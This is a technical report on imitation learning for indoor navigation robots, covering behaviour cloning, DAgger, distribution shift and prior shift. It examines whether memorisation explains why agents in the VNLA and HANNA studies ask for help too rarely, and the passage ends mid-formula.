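# Memorised training episodes and poor generalisation in agents trained by imitation

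## How agents learn by imitation, and how training and test can differ

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task by copying examples of the task being done. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and robots that navigate buildings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write that it is appealing because people can often demonstrate a behaviour easily but struggle to write down a reward that would produce it. The learner is called the agent, and the source of correct actions is called the teacher. A teacher can be a human or a program, and it need not be an expert (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*).

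An agent can copy its teacher almost perfectly on the training examples and still do badly somewhere new. Some agents also learn when to ask for help, yet they can get lost in an unfamiliar building and not ask. In a few sentences of an appendix to *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) suggested that this happened because their agent had memorised its training examples, rarely made mistakes on them any more, and so became biased against asking. To judge that suggestion, we have to distinguish several ways in which training can differ from test, which are easy to confuse.

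### A robot looks for a mug

In *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019), a robot is asked to find an object, such as a mug, in a photorealistic simulator of real homes. The robot has a camera, but no map and no reading of its position. At each step it turns, moves to a neighbouring spot or stops. An episode is one attempt, from the request to the end, and a trajectory is the record of what the robot observed and did during it. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Here it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action.

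The teacher in this task is a program that has the full floor plan and is available only during training. It computes the shortest path to the nearest mug and supplies the next move. The house also contains helpers, simulated people whom the robot can ask for directions, and they remain at test time. Real people are not always around, and they tire of questions, so the robot should ask only when asking is worth it. A second network, the help-request policy, decides at each step whether to ask. It has its own teacher, which marks the steps where the robot should have asked.

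### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

In behaviour cloning the teacher does the walking. Training then adjusts the policy until it predicts the teacher's action at each recorded step, as in any supervised learning problem. The usual penalty for one step is

loss = −log π(a* | o)

where o is what the robot observes, a* is the teacher's action, and π(a* | o) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. If the policy gives the teacher's left turn a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Only complete certainty in the teacher's action brings the loss to zero. Behaviour cloning minimises the average of this quantity over the situations s that the teacher visited:

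minimise over π: average of −log π(a* | o) for s drawn from the teacher's episodes

Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher encounters. A teacher that always takes the shortest path never enters a dead end, so no example shows how to get out of one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that once the agent makes a mistake, it may meet observations quite unlike those in the demonstrations and make further mistakes.

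Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher first walks the robot around, and a policy learns from those tours. Then the policy takes control. The robot blunders about, and for every situation it reaches, cupboard included, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there. These labelled situations join the old ones in a single dataset, a new policy learns from the whole of it, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the teacher may keep control part of the time, because a raw policy wanders into places that a better one would never visit. The aim is now

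minimise over π: average of −log π(a* | o) for s drawn from the agent's own episodes

DAgger leaves the loss inside the average unchanged, but it needs a teacher that can label any situation on demand. This takes little effort when the teacher is a shortest-path program and a great deal when it is a person. That effort is one reason behaviour cloning remains the dominant method when only a fixed set of recordings is available, as Foster and colleagues note.

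### Who acts, where, and how well

Researchers use "distribution shift" for any difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets at test. The term covers at least three separate kinds of difference here, and a remedy for one can fail to fix the others.

One difference between training and test is who chooses the actions. Under behaviour cloning, the teacher chooses them in training and the robot chooses them at test, a mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues list as a known disadvantage of the method. It can do harm even in the house where the robot was trained. Suppose the robot chooses the same action as the teacher on 95 steps in 100, both on the recorded tours and on new teacher-led tours of the same house, so the training figure is not inflated. When the robot walks alone, one of its wrong steps takes it into a laundry room that no tour entered, and the 95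 per cent figure no longer applies.

The place may also change between training and test, with a new building, layout or set of objects. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "context" for whatever stays fixed within an episode but may vary between episodes. For the mug robot, the context is the house and everything in it. A robot that learns by DAgger already controls its own movements in training, so moving it to a new house changes only the context. Its success rate need not fall. After practice in enough houses, the robot might find the mug 60 per cent of the time in both old and new houses.

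A difference between training and test usually hurts performance. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) built Labyrinth, a generator of small mazes that guarantees that no test maze appears in training. They trained several methods on five-by-five mazes and let the agents practise only in the training mazes. DAgger, which lets the agent act during training, reached the goal in 57 per cent of the training mazes and 4 per cent of the test mazes; behaviour cloning reached it in 37 and 2 per cent. Neither method mastered even the training mazes, so the comparison is rough, but letting the agent act during training clearly helped it very little in new mazes.

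Training and test can also differ in the robot's competence, which matters most to the help-request policy. Suppose a robot acts for itself throughout training and repeats the same 500 errands in one house until it hardly ever goes wrong. On new errands in that house, it goes wrong a third of the time. It therefore needs help more often in the test, even though the house is the same and the robot is in control both times. Whether "ask" is the right label for a step depends on how the robot itself would carry on from there, so training produces fewer and fewer examples labelled "ask" as its navigation improves.

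Suppose a fraction p of the training steps are labelled "ask", and nothing in the robot's observations distinguishes them from the other steps. If the policy asks with probability q at every step, its average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p. If one step in a hundred is labelled "ask", the policy therefore minimises its loss by asking with probability 0.01. It will keep asking at that rate on new errands, even if the robot needs help on every third step. A policy that could detect when the robot is lost would avoid this problem, but it would have to learn to do so from the same few examples.

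DAgger lets the agent act during training but adds no new houses. It could worsen the shortage of "ask" examples by making the robot very good in its training houses, although the original algorithm reduces this effect by keeping the robot's early mistakes in its dataset. An agent that learns only from its latest episodes loses those early examples.

### Why a high training score settles little

The teacher in the mug example uses a floor plan that the robot does not have, and the robot's camera image often gives no clue to where the kitchen is. The policy can still lower its loss by storing the detail that the teacher turns left from the striped rug in this house. Memorisation here means succeeding on training episodes by storing details that do not carry over to new ones. A policy that had learned something general, such as that kitchens tend to be next to dining tables, would make the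 same left turn and get the same training score.

The clearest demonstration comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from a teacher. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. Training reward reached the maximum in every case, but reward on new mazes varied widely, and the agents trained on only ten mazes did badly throughout. The researchers then randomly labelled each object in each training maze as good or bad, and kept the labels fixed for that maze. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum training reward, which they could only have done by memorising the mazes, because no general rule could predict the labels.

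Imitation learners show the same thing to a lesser degree. When Gavenski and Rodrigues trained behaviour cloning ten times longer, it solved every training maze and 34 per cent of the test mazes. With a stronger image-processing network, it again solved every training maze but solved 53 per cent of the test mazes, so the training scores alone could not distinguish the two agents.

Testing an agent from new starting conditions reveals little about generalisation if those conditions barely differ from the ones in training. In MountainCar, a standard toy problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded the actions of one expert episode and replayed them in 100 new episodes, regardless of what the car was doing. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they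 looked up the nearest recorded state at each moment and copied the expert's action there. This scored 3,530, against the expert's 3,536. Both methods only reused recorded actions, yet they passed tests that many papers had used as evidence of learning.

### Seen and unseen environments

Navigation researchers usually report one test score for seen environments, which supplied training episodes, and another for unseen environments, which did not. Nguyen and Daumé trained an agent in 51 buildings, then tested it on about 5,000 tasks in those buildings and about 5,000 in ten others. The test tasks in the seen buildings were still new, since the agent had never received them there during training.

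A drop from training tasks to new tasks in the same buildings suggests that success depended on the particular episodes. A further drop in other buildings suggests that it also depended on the particular buildings. Nguyen and colleagues give a plausible example of how an agent could rely on memory of a building. The agent may never have had to find an armchair in a certain living room, but if it has gone to that room for other objects, it can get there from memory. This is useful for a robot that will only ever work in one house, but it doesn't help the robot find its way around a different one.

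The generalisation gap puts a number on the difference:

gap = success in training or seen conditions − success in unseen conditions

The gap is training success minus test success, in that order, because training success also includes whatever the agent remembers of individual episodes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a small gap is no achievement in itself, since a policy that acts at random has one too. In the mug task, an agent that moved at random succeeded 0.54 per cent of the time in seen buildings and 0.46 per cent in unseen ones, so its gap was tiny even though it almost always failed.

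The gap between training and test performance is also not a pure measure of memorisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats it as the extent of overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training data, in a video game whose training and test levels come from the same random generator. Overfitting remained noticeable there even with 16,000 training levels. Ten unseen houses are a much smaller sample, and they may happen to be harder than the training houses. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) uses the word more loosely, so that a network can memorise individual examples without any significant gap between training and test. This report counts stored details as memorisation only where they account for success that fails to carry over from training to test.

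### What a conservative agent does

Nguyen and Daumé describe the help-request policy that their agent learned as conservative, meaning that the agent asks for help less often than it needs to but is usually right when it does ask. Suppose the mug robot needs help at 40 steps and asks at 20, and that 17 of those 20 requests are warranted. Its precision, the share of its requests that are warranted, is 85 per cent. Its recall, the share of the 40 steps at which it made a warranted request, is about 43 per cent.

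A robot that is conservative about asking for help takes more risk, because it may keep walking when it is lost, perhaps towards a staircase. Counting its requests is not enough to show how conservative it is. A robot might ask twice per errand at home and four times in a strange house, and still be more conservative in the strange house if it needed help five times as often there. Somebody has to judge, at each step, whether the robot needed help.

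## The navigation agent that learned not to ask for help

Nguyen and colleagues trained robots with a program that used five rules to determine, at each training step, whether the robot needed help. They compared robots trained on different subsets of the rules. Two of the rules require the floor plan, and a robot that learned from only those two did barely better in unfamiliar houses than one that never asked for help. To try to explain this, they suggested that the robot had memorised training examples.

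### The task and the helper

The task is Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance, or VNLA. A user gives the robot a goal of the form "find [object] in [room]", for instance a pillow in one of the bedrooms, and the robot succeeds if it stops within two metres' walk of a suitable object. The houses come from Matterport3D, a collection of scans of 90 residential buildings. Nguyen and colleagues used 61 of them for training, 11 for development and 18 for testing. At each step the robot receives one camera image and chooses one of six actions: turning the camera 30 degrees left, right, up or down, moving forward to the next viewpoint, or stopping.

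The training set had 94,798 tasks, each needing between 5 and 25 actions by the shortest route. The final test had 4,917 new tasks in the training houses and 5,001 in unseen houses. For each combination of house, room and object, the sampling procedure moved at most ten tasks into a test set and left any others for training. A test task in a training house may therefore differ from a training task only in where the robot starts.

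The helper is a program that remains available at test time. When the robot asks, the helper looks up the next k = 4 correct actions and puts them into words, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left" (the 60-degree turn counts as two actions). The robot still has to interpret the sentence and carry it out. In Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, a blog post about the project, the researchers explain why they rationed these answers: since asking improves its success, an agent without a limit would learn to ask at every step. The budget for an episode is

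B = T · τ / k

where T is the number of steps allowed and τ is the share of those steps that help may cover, which the researchers set at 0.4. An episode of 25 steps, the longest allowed at test, gives 25 × 0.4 / 4 = 2.5 requests. The program turns this into a whole number by drawing two or three with equal probability.

At test time, the program estimates T from training routes between the same types of room. In training, T is about the length of the shortest path, so the robot has little time to wander before the episode ends.

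### Who acts during training

The robot has a navigation policy and a help-request policy. At each step, the navigation policy computes a provisional probability for every action. The help-request policy receives those probabilities, along with the image, the remaining budget and the internal state of the navigation network, and decides whether to ask. If the robot asks, the helper's sentence goes in front of the user's goal, and the navigation policy runs again with the longer instruction.

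Control passes back and forth in training, but not at test:

| Decision | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | Help-request teacher | Help-request policy |
| Movement in the four steps covered by an answer | Navigation teacher | Navigation policy |
| All other movement | Navigation policy | Navigation policy |

The approach in the middle row solves a problem that arises when the robot doesn't follow the helper's directions. If the helper says "turn left, go forward" and the robot turns right, the directions no longer lead to the goal. A teacher that kept to them would be giving bad lessons, but one that switched to a new shortest path would be training the robot to disregard the helper. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this conflict by letting the navigation teacher move the robot until it had completed the directions.

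Under this arrangement, a robot in training always gets the help that the rules prescribe, as long as it has requests left. But at test time, a robot that fails to ask for help continues into places the teacher would have steered it away from.

The training procedure also updates both policies from the current episodes and, unlike the original DAgger, keeps no old ones. By the end, the policies are no longer training on the clumsy episodes of the first few rounds. The procedure makes 100,000 updates on batches of 100, so if each item in a batch is one task, the robot practises every training task about 105 times. To limit overfitting, Nguyen and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. The robot still has plenty of opportunity to memorise tasks it repeats that often.

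### Five rules for when to ask

The ideal moment to ask depends on the internal state of the robot and on a navigation skill that keeps changing, so computing it exactly would be very expensive. The help-request teacher uses rules of thumb instead. It marks a step "ask" if any of these holds:

- (a) The robot is more than δ metres from the shortest path, with δ = 8 in the main experiments.
- (b) The robot is "confused", meaning that its provisional probabilities are spread fairly evenly over the actions.
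- (c) The robot has stayed at the same viewpoint for the last nine steps.
- (d) The robot has at least as many requests left as steps.
- (e) The robot is at a goal, but its most probable action is to move forward.

Rule (b) relies on entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. With six actions, the teacher marks "ask" when

log 6 − H(p) < 1, where H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

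The maximum entropy is log 6, about 1.79 in natural logarithms, when all six actions are equally likely. If the probability is split evenly between two actions, the entropy is 0.69, which is 1.10 below the maximum, so the robot does not count as confused. If it is split evenly among three, the entropy is only 0.69 below the maximum, and the rule applies.

The robot could check rules (b), (c) and (d) itself, because it has its own probabilities, can detect whether it has moved, and can count steps and requests. Rules (a) and (e) require the shortest path or the target's location, which only the teacher has.

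Rules (a) and (e) depend on the robot making mistakes, so they produce fewer "ask" labels as its navigation improves, and none once it navigates perfectly. Rule (d) can still produce them, because a robot with three unused requests and three steps left gets the label "ask" however well it has done.

### What asking was worth

Nguyen and colleagues compared five ways of deciding when to ask. The figures are success rates in per cent.

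| When the robot asks | Seen houses | Unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.39 | 6.36 |
| From the first step until the budget runs out | 40.33 | 20.00 |
| At random steps | 42.98 | 25.05 |
| When its learned policy chooses to | 52.09 | 34.50 |
| When the teacher's rules apply | 52.26 | 34.95 |

Help made the most difference in unseen houses, where learned asking raised the success rate more than fivefold. Much of the difficulty there was in finding the way. Without help, the robot ended up in the right type of room in 49 per cent of the seen tasks but only 14 per cent of the unseen ones. With learned asking, those figures rose to 65 and 45 per cent.

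The timing of the robot's requests also matters. Three requests on consecutive steps give overlapping directions that cover six steps, whereas three well-spaced requests cover twelve. This may partly explain why asking at the outset did worst of the four methods that used help.

The last two rows of the table are almost equal, which limits how much harm any reluctance to ask can have done in the full system. The teacher decides when to ask during training in both cases, so the two robots differ only at test, when one relies on its learned policy and the other has a teacher with the floor plan to decide for it. If the learned policy had often failed to ask when help would have rescued the robot, the robot with the teacher should have done clearly better, especially in the unseen houses, but its lead there was 0.45 percentage points. So the full agent, trained on all five rules, is a poor example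 of an agent that does not ask. Nguyen and colleagues' results with some of the rules removed provide a better one.

### The ablation

In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Nguyen and colleagues trained robots on rules (a) and (e) alone, with three thresholds for rule (a), and another robot on (b), (c) and (d). The figures are again success rates in per cent, with 95 per cent margins.

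| Rules in training | Seen houses | Unseen houses |
|---|---|---|
| None; the robot never asks | 28.39 ± 0.00 | 6.36 ± 0.00 |
| (a) and (e), δ = 2 metres | 30.36 ± 0.13 | 8.49 ± 0.08 |
| (a) and (e), δ = 4 metres | 39.46 ± 0.05 | 8.78 ± 0.04 |
| (a) and (e), δ = 8 metres | 30.71 ± 0.05 | 5.64 ± 0.00 |
| (b), (c) and (d) | 51.89 ± 0.24 | 35.52 ± 0.29 |
| All five, δ = 8 metres | 52.09 ± 0.13 | 34.50 ± 0.23 |

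Rules (b), (c) and (d) produced essentially all the benefit of asking. Adding the other two changed success by +0.2 points in seen houses and −1.0 in unseen ones. The drop in unseen houses is weak evidence that the extra rules did harm, because the margins do not measure how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the robot again. They come from evaluating a trained robot five times with different draws of the request budget, so a robot that never asks has a margin of exactly zero.

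Nguyen and colleagues point out that the robot did not need to learn (b), (c) and (d) either, because a few lines of code could compute them at test time. Most of the success of "learned" asking therefore came from conditions that the robot could have computed without learning them.

Rules (a) and (e) did much worse. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as slightly better than not asking, which fits only some of the six results. With the 8-metre threshold, the robot did worse than the never-asking robot in unseen houses, and with the 4-metre threshold it gained 11 points in seen ones.

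In the 4-metre result, success rose over never asking by 39 per cent in seen houses and 38 per cent in unseen ones. The gain in unseen houses was only 2.4 points, but the similar proportions suggest that the skill was not limited to familiar houses. The largest difference between rules (a) and (e) and the others is that (b), (c) and (d) multiplied success in unseen houses by 5.6.

### The explanation from memorisation

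Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why (a) and (e) are hard to learn: Matterport3D is small, and there is a mismatch between training and test. Near the end of training, they write, the agent "has memorized the training examples and rarely makes mistakes", so it becomes biased against asking for help and generalises poorly to new examples.

A robot that rarely makes mistakes in training may become biased against asking for help. As we have seen, a robot with no clue to whether it is lost will learn to ask at the average training rate. A robot usually has some clue, but even a moderately good one may not be enough to prevent the bias. The following invented example shows why.

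Suppose that 2 per cent of training steps need help. The robot can detect a cue, perhaps an odd pattern in its own action probabilities, that is ten times likelier when help is needed. Say it appears at 50 per cent of the steps that need help and 5 per cent of the steps that do not. Per 1,000 steps, the counts are:

| | Need help | Need help and show the cue | No help needed, but show the cue | Chance that help is needed, given the cue |
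|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 10 | 49 | 10/59 = 17% |
| Test | 400 | 200 | 30 | 200/230 = 87% |

In training, the cue raises the chance that help is needed from 2 to 17 per cent. "Do not ask" is still the more likely label, so a robot that always takes its most probable action never asks for help. Its performance appears excellent because it agrees with the teacher 98 per cent of the time.

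If the robot is then placed in houses where it needs help at 40 per cent of steps, the same cue indicates an 87 per cent probability that it needs help, so it should ask. But training has fixed its estimate at 17 per cent, so it keeps walking. Over 1,000 steps, it misses all 400 where it needed help. Asking whenever the cue appeared would have caught 200 of them, with 30 unnecessary requests (ignoring the budget).

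The odds that help is needed, given the cue, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by ten. In training that is 1:49 × 10 = 10:49, and at test it is 2:3 × 10 = 20:3. To raise the odds above even in training, a cue would have to be more than 49 times likelier when help is needed than when it isn't. At test, it would have to be only more than 1.5 times likelier.

Statisticians call this prior shift or label shift: the labels change in frequency, but the observations that go with each label stay the same. In Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, the illustration is a disease outbreak, during which the same symptoms should lead to a different diagnosis because one disease has become commoner. The correction takes one line:

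new probability of a label ∝ old probability × (frequency at test / frequency in training)

This gives 0.17 × 20 = 3.4 for "ask" and 0.83 × 0.61 = 0.51 for "do not ask". Dividing 3.4 by the sum of the two, 3.91, gives the 87 per cent.

The formula is less useful than it might seem for a robot in an unfamiliar house. Someone would have to know or estimate how often the robot needs help there. The cue would also have to mean the same thing as before, but if the cue is an unfamiliar view, it will appear at nearly every step in a new house, whether or not the robot is lost. Finally, the 17 per cent has to be a well-calibrated probability to begin with. Classifiers often give over-confident probabilities, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), and Sipka and colleagues trace the over-confidence of image networks to overfitting.

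Rare help labels alone cannot stop a robot from asking for help. If a cue appeared only at steps that needed help, the robot should ask when it sees the cue, however rare the cue was in training. Rule (b) comes close to this, because the help-request policy receives as input the probabilities that define the rule. Memorisation should make rule (b) apply rarely in training too, since a robot that has memorised its routes is seldom undecided between three actions. Yet the robot that learned from (b), (c) and (d) did well in unseen houses. The memorisation argument can therefore explain the ablation only if the robot also cannot reliably tell when (a) and (e) apply.

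### A teacher who sees more than the robot

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a general result about such cases. A student that cannot see everything the teacher sees, and that minimises the usual imitation loss, learns the average of the teacher's answers over all the situations that look alike to it. For a help-request policy this means

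probability of asking, given o = average of the teacher's answer over all training situations that look like o

with "ask" counting as 1 and "do not ask" as 0. The proof applies the earlier calculation for a robot without a clue to each observation in turn: among the training steps that look like o, the loss is smallest when the robot asks as often as the teacher marked "ask".

Suppose the robot is in a corridor, and in 98 of every 100 training steps that look the same to it, it was on course and the teacher said nothing. In the other two it had strayed, and the teacher, who could consult the floor plan, marked "ask". The best imitation is to ask with probability 0.02, so a robot that always takes the more probable option never asks, even though it has learned the teacher's average answer correctly.

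The average can be quite unlike anything a sensible teacher would recommend. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has four doors. The first door earns 1 point but opens only with a code, which the player must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and goes straight to it. The student does not know, so it learns to open one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would do better to work out the code, but the teacher never demonstrates that because it doesn't need to.

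*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) states that a student can copy the teacher exactly if, once we know what the student sees, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to the teacher's answer. Rules (b), (c) and (d) meet this condition, or nearly so. Rules (a) and (e) do not, because two corridors can look identical although one lies on the shortest path and the other is ten metres away from it. We should therefore expect the pattern in the ablation even without memorisation.

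Recent work on indoor search gives some support to the idea that a better-informed teacher can be worse to learn from. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a navigation model to find as many objects of a given kind as possible. One imitated a teacher that knew where every target was, and the other imitated a teacher that had to enter a room and look to learn what was in it. With 2,000 steps in new houses, the all-knowing teacher found every target and the other teacher found 98 per cent. The all-knowing teacher's student found 65.5 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for the other student.

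The teachers also planned and moved differently, so Meher and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to information alone. Their students were learning where to walk rather than when to ask, but the mathematics of averaging is the same for any action a student copies.

One way to avoid averaging is to stop copying the teacher where the student cannot see enough. Weihs and colleagues had the student learn from rewards instead in those situations. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2021) trained a navigation agent to make requests entirely by trial and error.

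Averaging and memorisation can overlap. With only 61 training houses, a robot may be able to recognise a particular corridor by its wallpaper. If that corridor appears in only one house, and the robot was always off course there, the average covers a single house and the teacher's answer becomes predictable. The robot has in effect memorised the part of the floor plan that it cannot see. It could then imitate rule (a) very well in its training houses but have no basis for predicting the teacher's answer in a new one.

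Memorisation could therefore do damage in two ways. A robot that has memorised the training routes rarely makes mistakes, so it rarely receives the label "ask". If it has also memorised the houses, it can predict the remaining labels from details that do not carry over to new houses. Nguyen and colleagues describe the first problem, and their remark that the agent "generalizes poorly" is compatible with the second.

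### How far the evidence supports the explanation

According to the memorisation explanation, the robot memorises its training tasks and stops making mistakes. The label "ask" then becomes rare, so the robot seldom asks for help and fails in new houses. Nguyen and colleagues report figures only for the last step. They give no success rate on the training tasks, no count of "ask" labels early and late in training, and no number of requests during testing for any robot in the ablation.

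The margins in the ablation give an indirect hint about requests, because they arise from drawing new request budgets for each evaluation. In unseen houses, the robot with the 8-metre threshold had a margin of 0.00, as did the robot that never asks, even though one more or one fewer successful task would have changed its success rate by 0.02 points. An extra request in the budget evidently made no difference. The most likely reason is that the robot hardly ever used up its requests, and it may have made none. This fits the claim that it had learned not to ask.

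The result at the 2-metre threshold is harder to explain by robots asking too rarely. The margins there were 0.13 and 0.08, so the size of the budget affected that robot at least occasionally, and it presumably asked more often. Yet it gained only two points over never asking. If asking too rarely were the only problem, a robot that asked more should have succeeded more. The margins are a crude measure of how often a robot asked, but the comparison suggests that part of the problem was when the robots asked or how they used the answers.

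The labels would be rare at 8 metres even without memorisation. Neighbouring viewpoints are less than 5 metres apart, so the robot must make at least two forward moves away from the path before rule (a) applies. An episode lasts only about as long as the shortest route, so even a robot that navigates poorly would not trigger the rule very often.

In the main results, Nguyen and colleagues also tested all five rules with the teacher itself deciding when to ask, but they report no such test for (a) and (e) alone in the ablation. We therefore cannot tell whether the robots failed to learn these two rules or learned them but the rules were poor. By the time a robot is eight metres off course, it may be too late to ask, since one answer covers only four actions. If the teacher had also scored around 10 per cent in unseen houses when applying (a) and (e) perfectly at test, the robots' low score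 would not be evidence that they were reluctant to ask.

The robots also differed in how much practice they had with the helper. Each one learned to follow directions from the answers that its own rules triggered in training. A robot whose teacher seldom asked for help would have had little practice, and might do badly even when it got help. The full agent did not have this problem. When Nguyen and colleagues let the helper take over the controls as well as give directions in words, the agent succeeded in unseen houses 34.56 per cent of the time, against 34.50 per cent with words alone. They did not run that test on the robots with fewer rules.

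Nguyen and colleagues blame the small dataset as well as memorisation. They expected (a) and (e) to be more useful in a larger collection of buildings such as Gibson, which they could not use because it had few object labels. The two explanations are hard to separate by adding houses, because an improvement would be consistent with both. More houses give the robot more examples of what being off course looks like, and they also make the training tasks harder to memorise.

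The full agent's behaviour in unseen houses also seems at odds with a general bias against asking. It made more than half of its requests in the first 20 per cent of the steps, and it tended to ask even earlier in unseen houses than in seen ones. This could be a sensible response to an unfamiliar place. However, Nguyen and colleagues plotted the timing of the requests, not their number, so the agent may have asked earlier without asking more. It had also learned all five rules, and rule (b) could have prompted the early requests regardless of what happened to (a) and (e).

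No experiment in the study varied memorisation while holding everything else fixed. Such an experiment could train two robots on the same rules, in the same houses, for the same number of updates. One robot would repeat a fixed list of tasks, while the other would keep receiving new ones so that it continued to make mistakes. If the explanation is right, the second robot should receive more "ask" labels late in training and, in an unseen house, ask at more of the steps where it needs help. Checking the mechanism would also require measuring how well each robot did on its training tasks and running a version in which the teacher decides when the robot asks during testing.

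Nguyen and colleagues released their code and data, so others could at least count the agent's requests for help without a new study. Nguyen and Daumé measured the precision and recall of an agent's requests in their later task with simulated human helpers.

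## A second ablation study, with simulated human helpers

The mug errand comes from HANNA, a simulator that Nguyen and Daumé built after the first navigation study. This time they counted the agent's requests for help and measured how often it recognised that it was in trouble. They also stated explicitly that training the two policies together creates a conflict, because an agent that navigates better produces fewer examples of needing help. Their evidence is one ablation, and it weakened when they repeated their tests under a stricter procedure.

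### Helpers who know part of the house

The robot can ask a helper for directions only from within two metres, and each helper can describe only routes that start near it. The helper picks the route that passes closest to the goal and gives the robot written directions, along with a picture of the place where the robot should leave the route. When the robot leaves the route, it also gets a picture of the goal. People wrote the directions for an earlier dataset, so the robot has to interpret ordinary English such as "Walk straight to the carpet in the living room". The robot can make any number of requests, but one answer may take it only part of the way.

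The training set had 82,484 errands. With 30,000 updates on batches of 32, the robot was trained on each errand about 12 times, compared with about 105 times in the first study, so it had less opportunity to memorise individual errands.

### A teacher that waits until the end

Because the right label depends on what the robot does next, the help-request teacher waits until the episode is over and then labels all the steps at once. It marks a step "ask" if the robot had not already asked at that spot and at least one of these conditions holds:

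- Lost: the robot never gets closer to its target later in the episode than it is at this step.
- Uncertain and wrong: the robot's probabilities are spread over several actions, and its most probable action is not the one the navigation teacher recommends.

Suppose that, early in training, the robot's distance from the mug over seven steps is 12, 10, 9, 11, 12, 12 and 12 metres. After each of the first two steps, the robot later gets closer to the mug than it was at that step. From the third step onwards it never does, so the teacher marks those five steps as lost. Late in training, the distances on the same errand might be 12, 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0 metres. The robot gets closer after every step until it arrives, so the teacher marks none as lost.

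The second condition disappears in a similar way. If the imitation loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the policy gives the teacher's action a probability above one half. That action must then be the most probable one, so the robot cannot be "uncertain and wrong". Training the navigation policy to lower its loss therefore removes "ask" labels directly, one step at a time.

In HANNA, the robot's own policies make all the decisions during training, including whether to ask for help, which the help-request teacher decided in the first study. This should partly correct any tendency to ask too rarely, because a robot that does so in its training houses will get stuck there and receive more "ask" labels. It won't help a robot that copes well in its training houses and would get stuck only in new ones.

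Successful requests may also remove "ask" labels. Suppose the robot asks at the third step, follows the directions and finds the mug. Because it later got closer, it was by definition not lost at the third step. Unless it was also uncertain and wrong, the correct label is "do not ask", even though asking helped it find the mug. Nguyen and Daumé's proof that the teacher is optimal assumes that any later progress happened without help, which need not be true here.

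### How well the agent did

In the original tests, the researchers ran robots in batches of 32. Whenever one robot switched between its errand and a helper's directions, the program also cleared part of the short-term memory of the other 31. This got some robots out of loops and raised success by one or two percentage points, but each robot's result then depended on which others were in its batch. The researchers later tested the robots one at a time and recommended those results for comparisons:

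| When the robot asks | Success in seen houses (%) | Requests per task | Success in unseen houses (%) | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.21 | 0 | 8.10 | 0 |
| At random, with probability 0.2 per step | 78.40 | 4.1 | 35.97 | 6.6 |
| After every five steps of walking | 86.63 | 3.5 | 33.62 | 7.1 |
| When its learned policy chooses to | 86.67 | 2.7 | 45.43 | 4.4 |
| Same, but the teacher carries out the directions | 90.19 | 2.4 | 79.01 | 3.0 |

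In unseen houses, the learned policy had the highest success rate of the first four and made the fewest requests of those that asked for help. In the first study, by contrast, rules that depended on the floor plan were almost useless to the robot. Both of HANNA's main conditions also depend on the floor plan, because the teacher needs it to measure distance and to know the right action. Evidently a robot can learn something useful from a teacher that sees more than it does.

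The last row of the table limits how many of the remaining failures could be due to reluctance to ask. When the navigation teacher took over the walking after each request, success in unseen houses rose from 45 to 79 per cent. This eliminated about three fifths of the failures, even though the robot made fewer requests per task. The robot's main difficulty in an unfamiliar house was therefore following the directions it received.

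Another comparison suggests why this was easier in familiar houses. When helpers gave the robot only a picture of the destination, it succeeded in 84.29 per cent of tasks in seen houses and 29.91 per cent in unseen ones. Adding written directions raised success by 2.4 points in seen houses and 15.5 points in unseen ones. Nguyen and Daumé attribute the small gain in seen houses to memorisation, because the robot can use a picture alone to reach a place it remembers. This is better evidence of memorisation than anything in the first study, although it concerns memory of the houses, not of individual training episodes.

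### What was conservative

The help-request network also has to predict which of the teacher's conditions hold at each step. In unseen houses, its precision was 76.9 per cent for "lost" and 86.6 per cent for "uncertain and wrong". *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents* (Nguyen, 2022), a doctoral dissertation that covers the same experiment, gives the recall as 46.2 and 33.2 per cent, and the accuracy (the share of all steps predicted correctly) as 75.5 and 81.3 per cent.

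Together, these figures determine how often each condition actually held. Every wrong prediction is either a miss or a false alarm, so

share of steps where the condition holds = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

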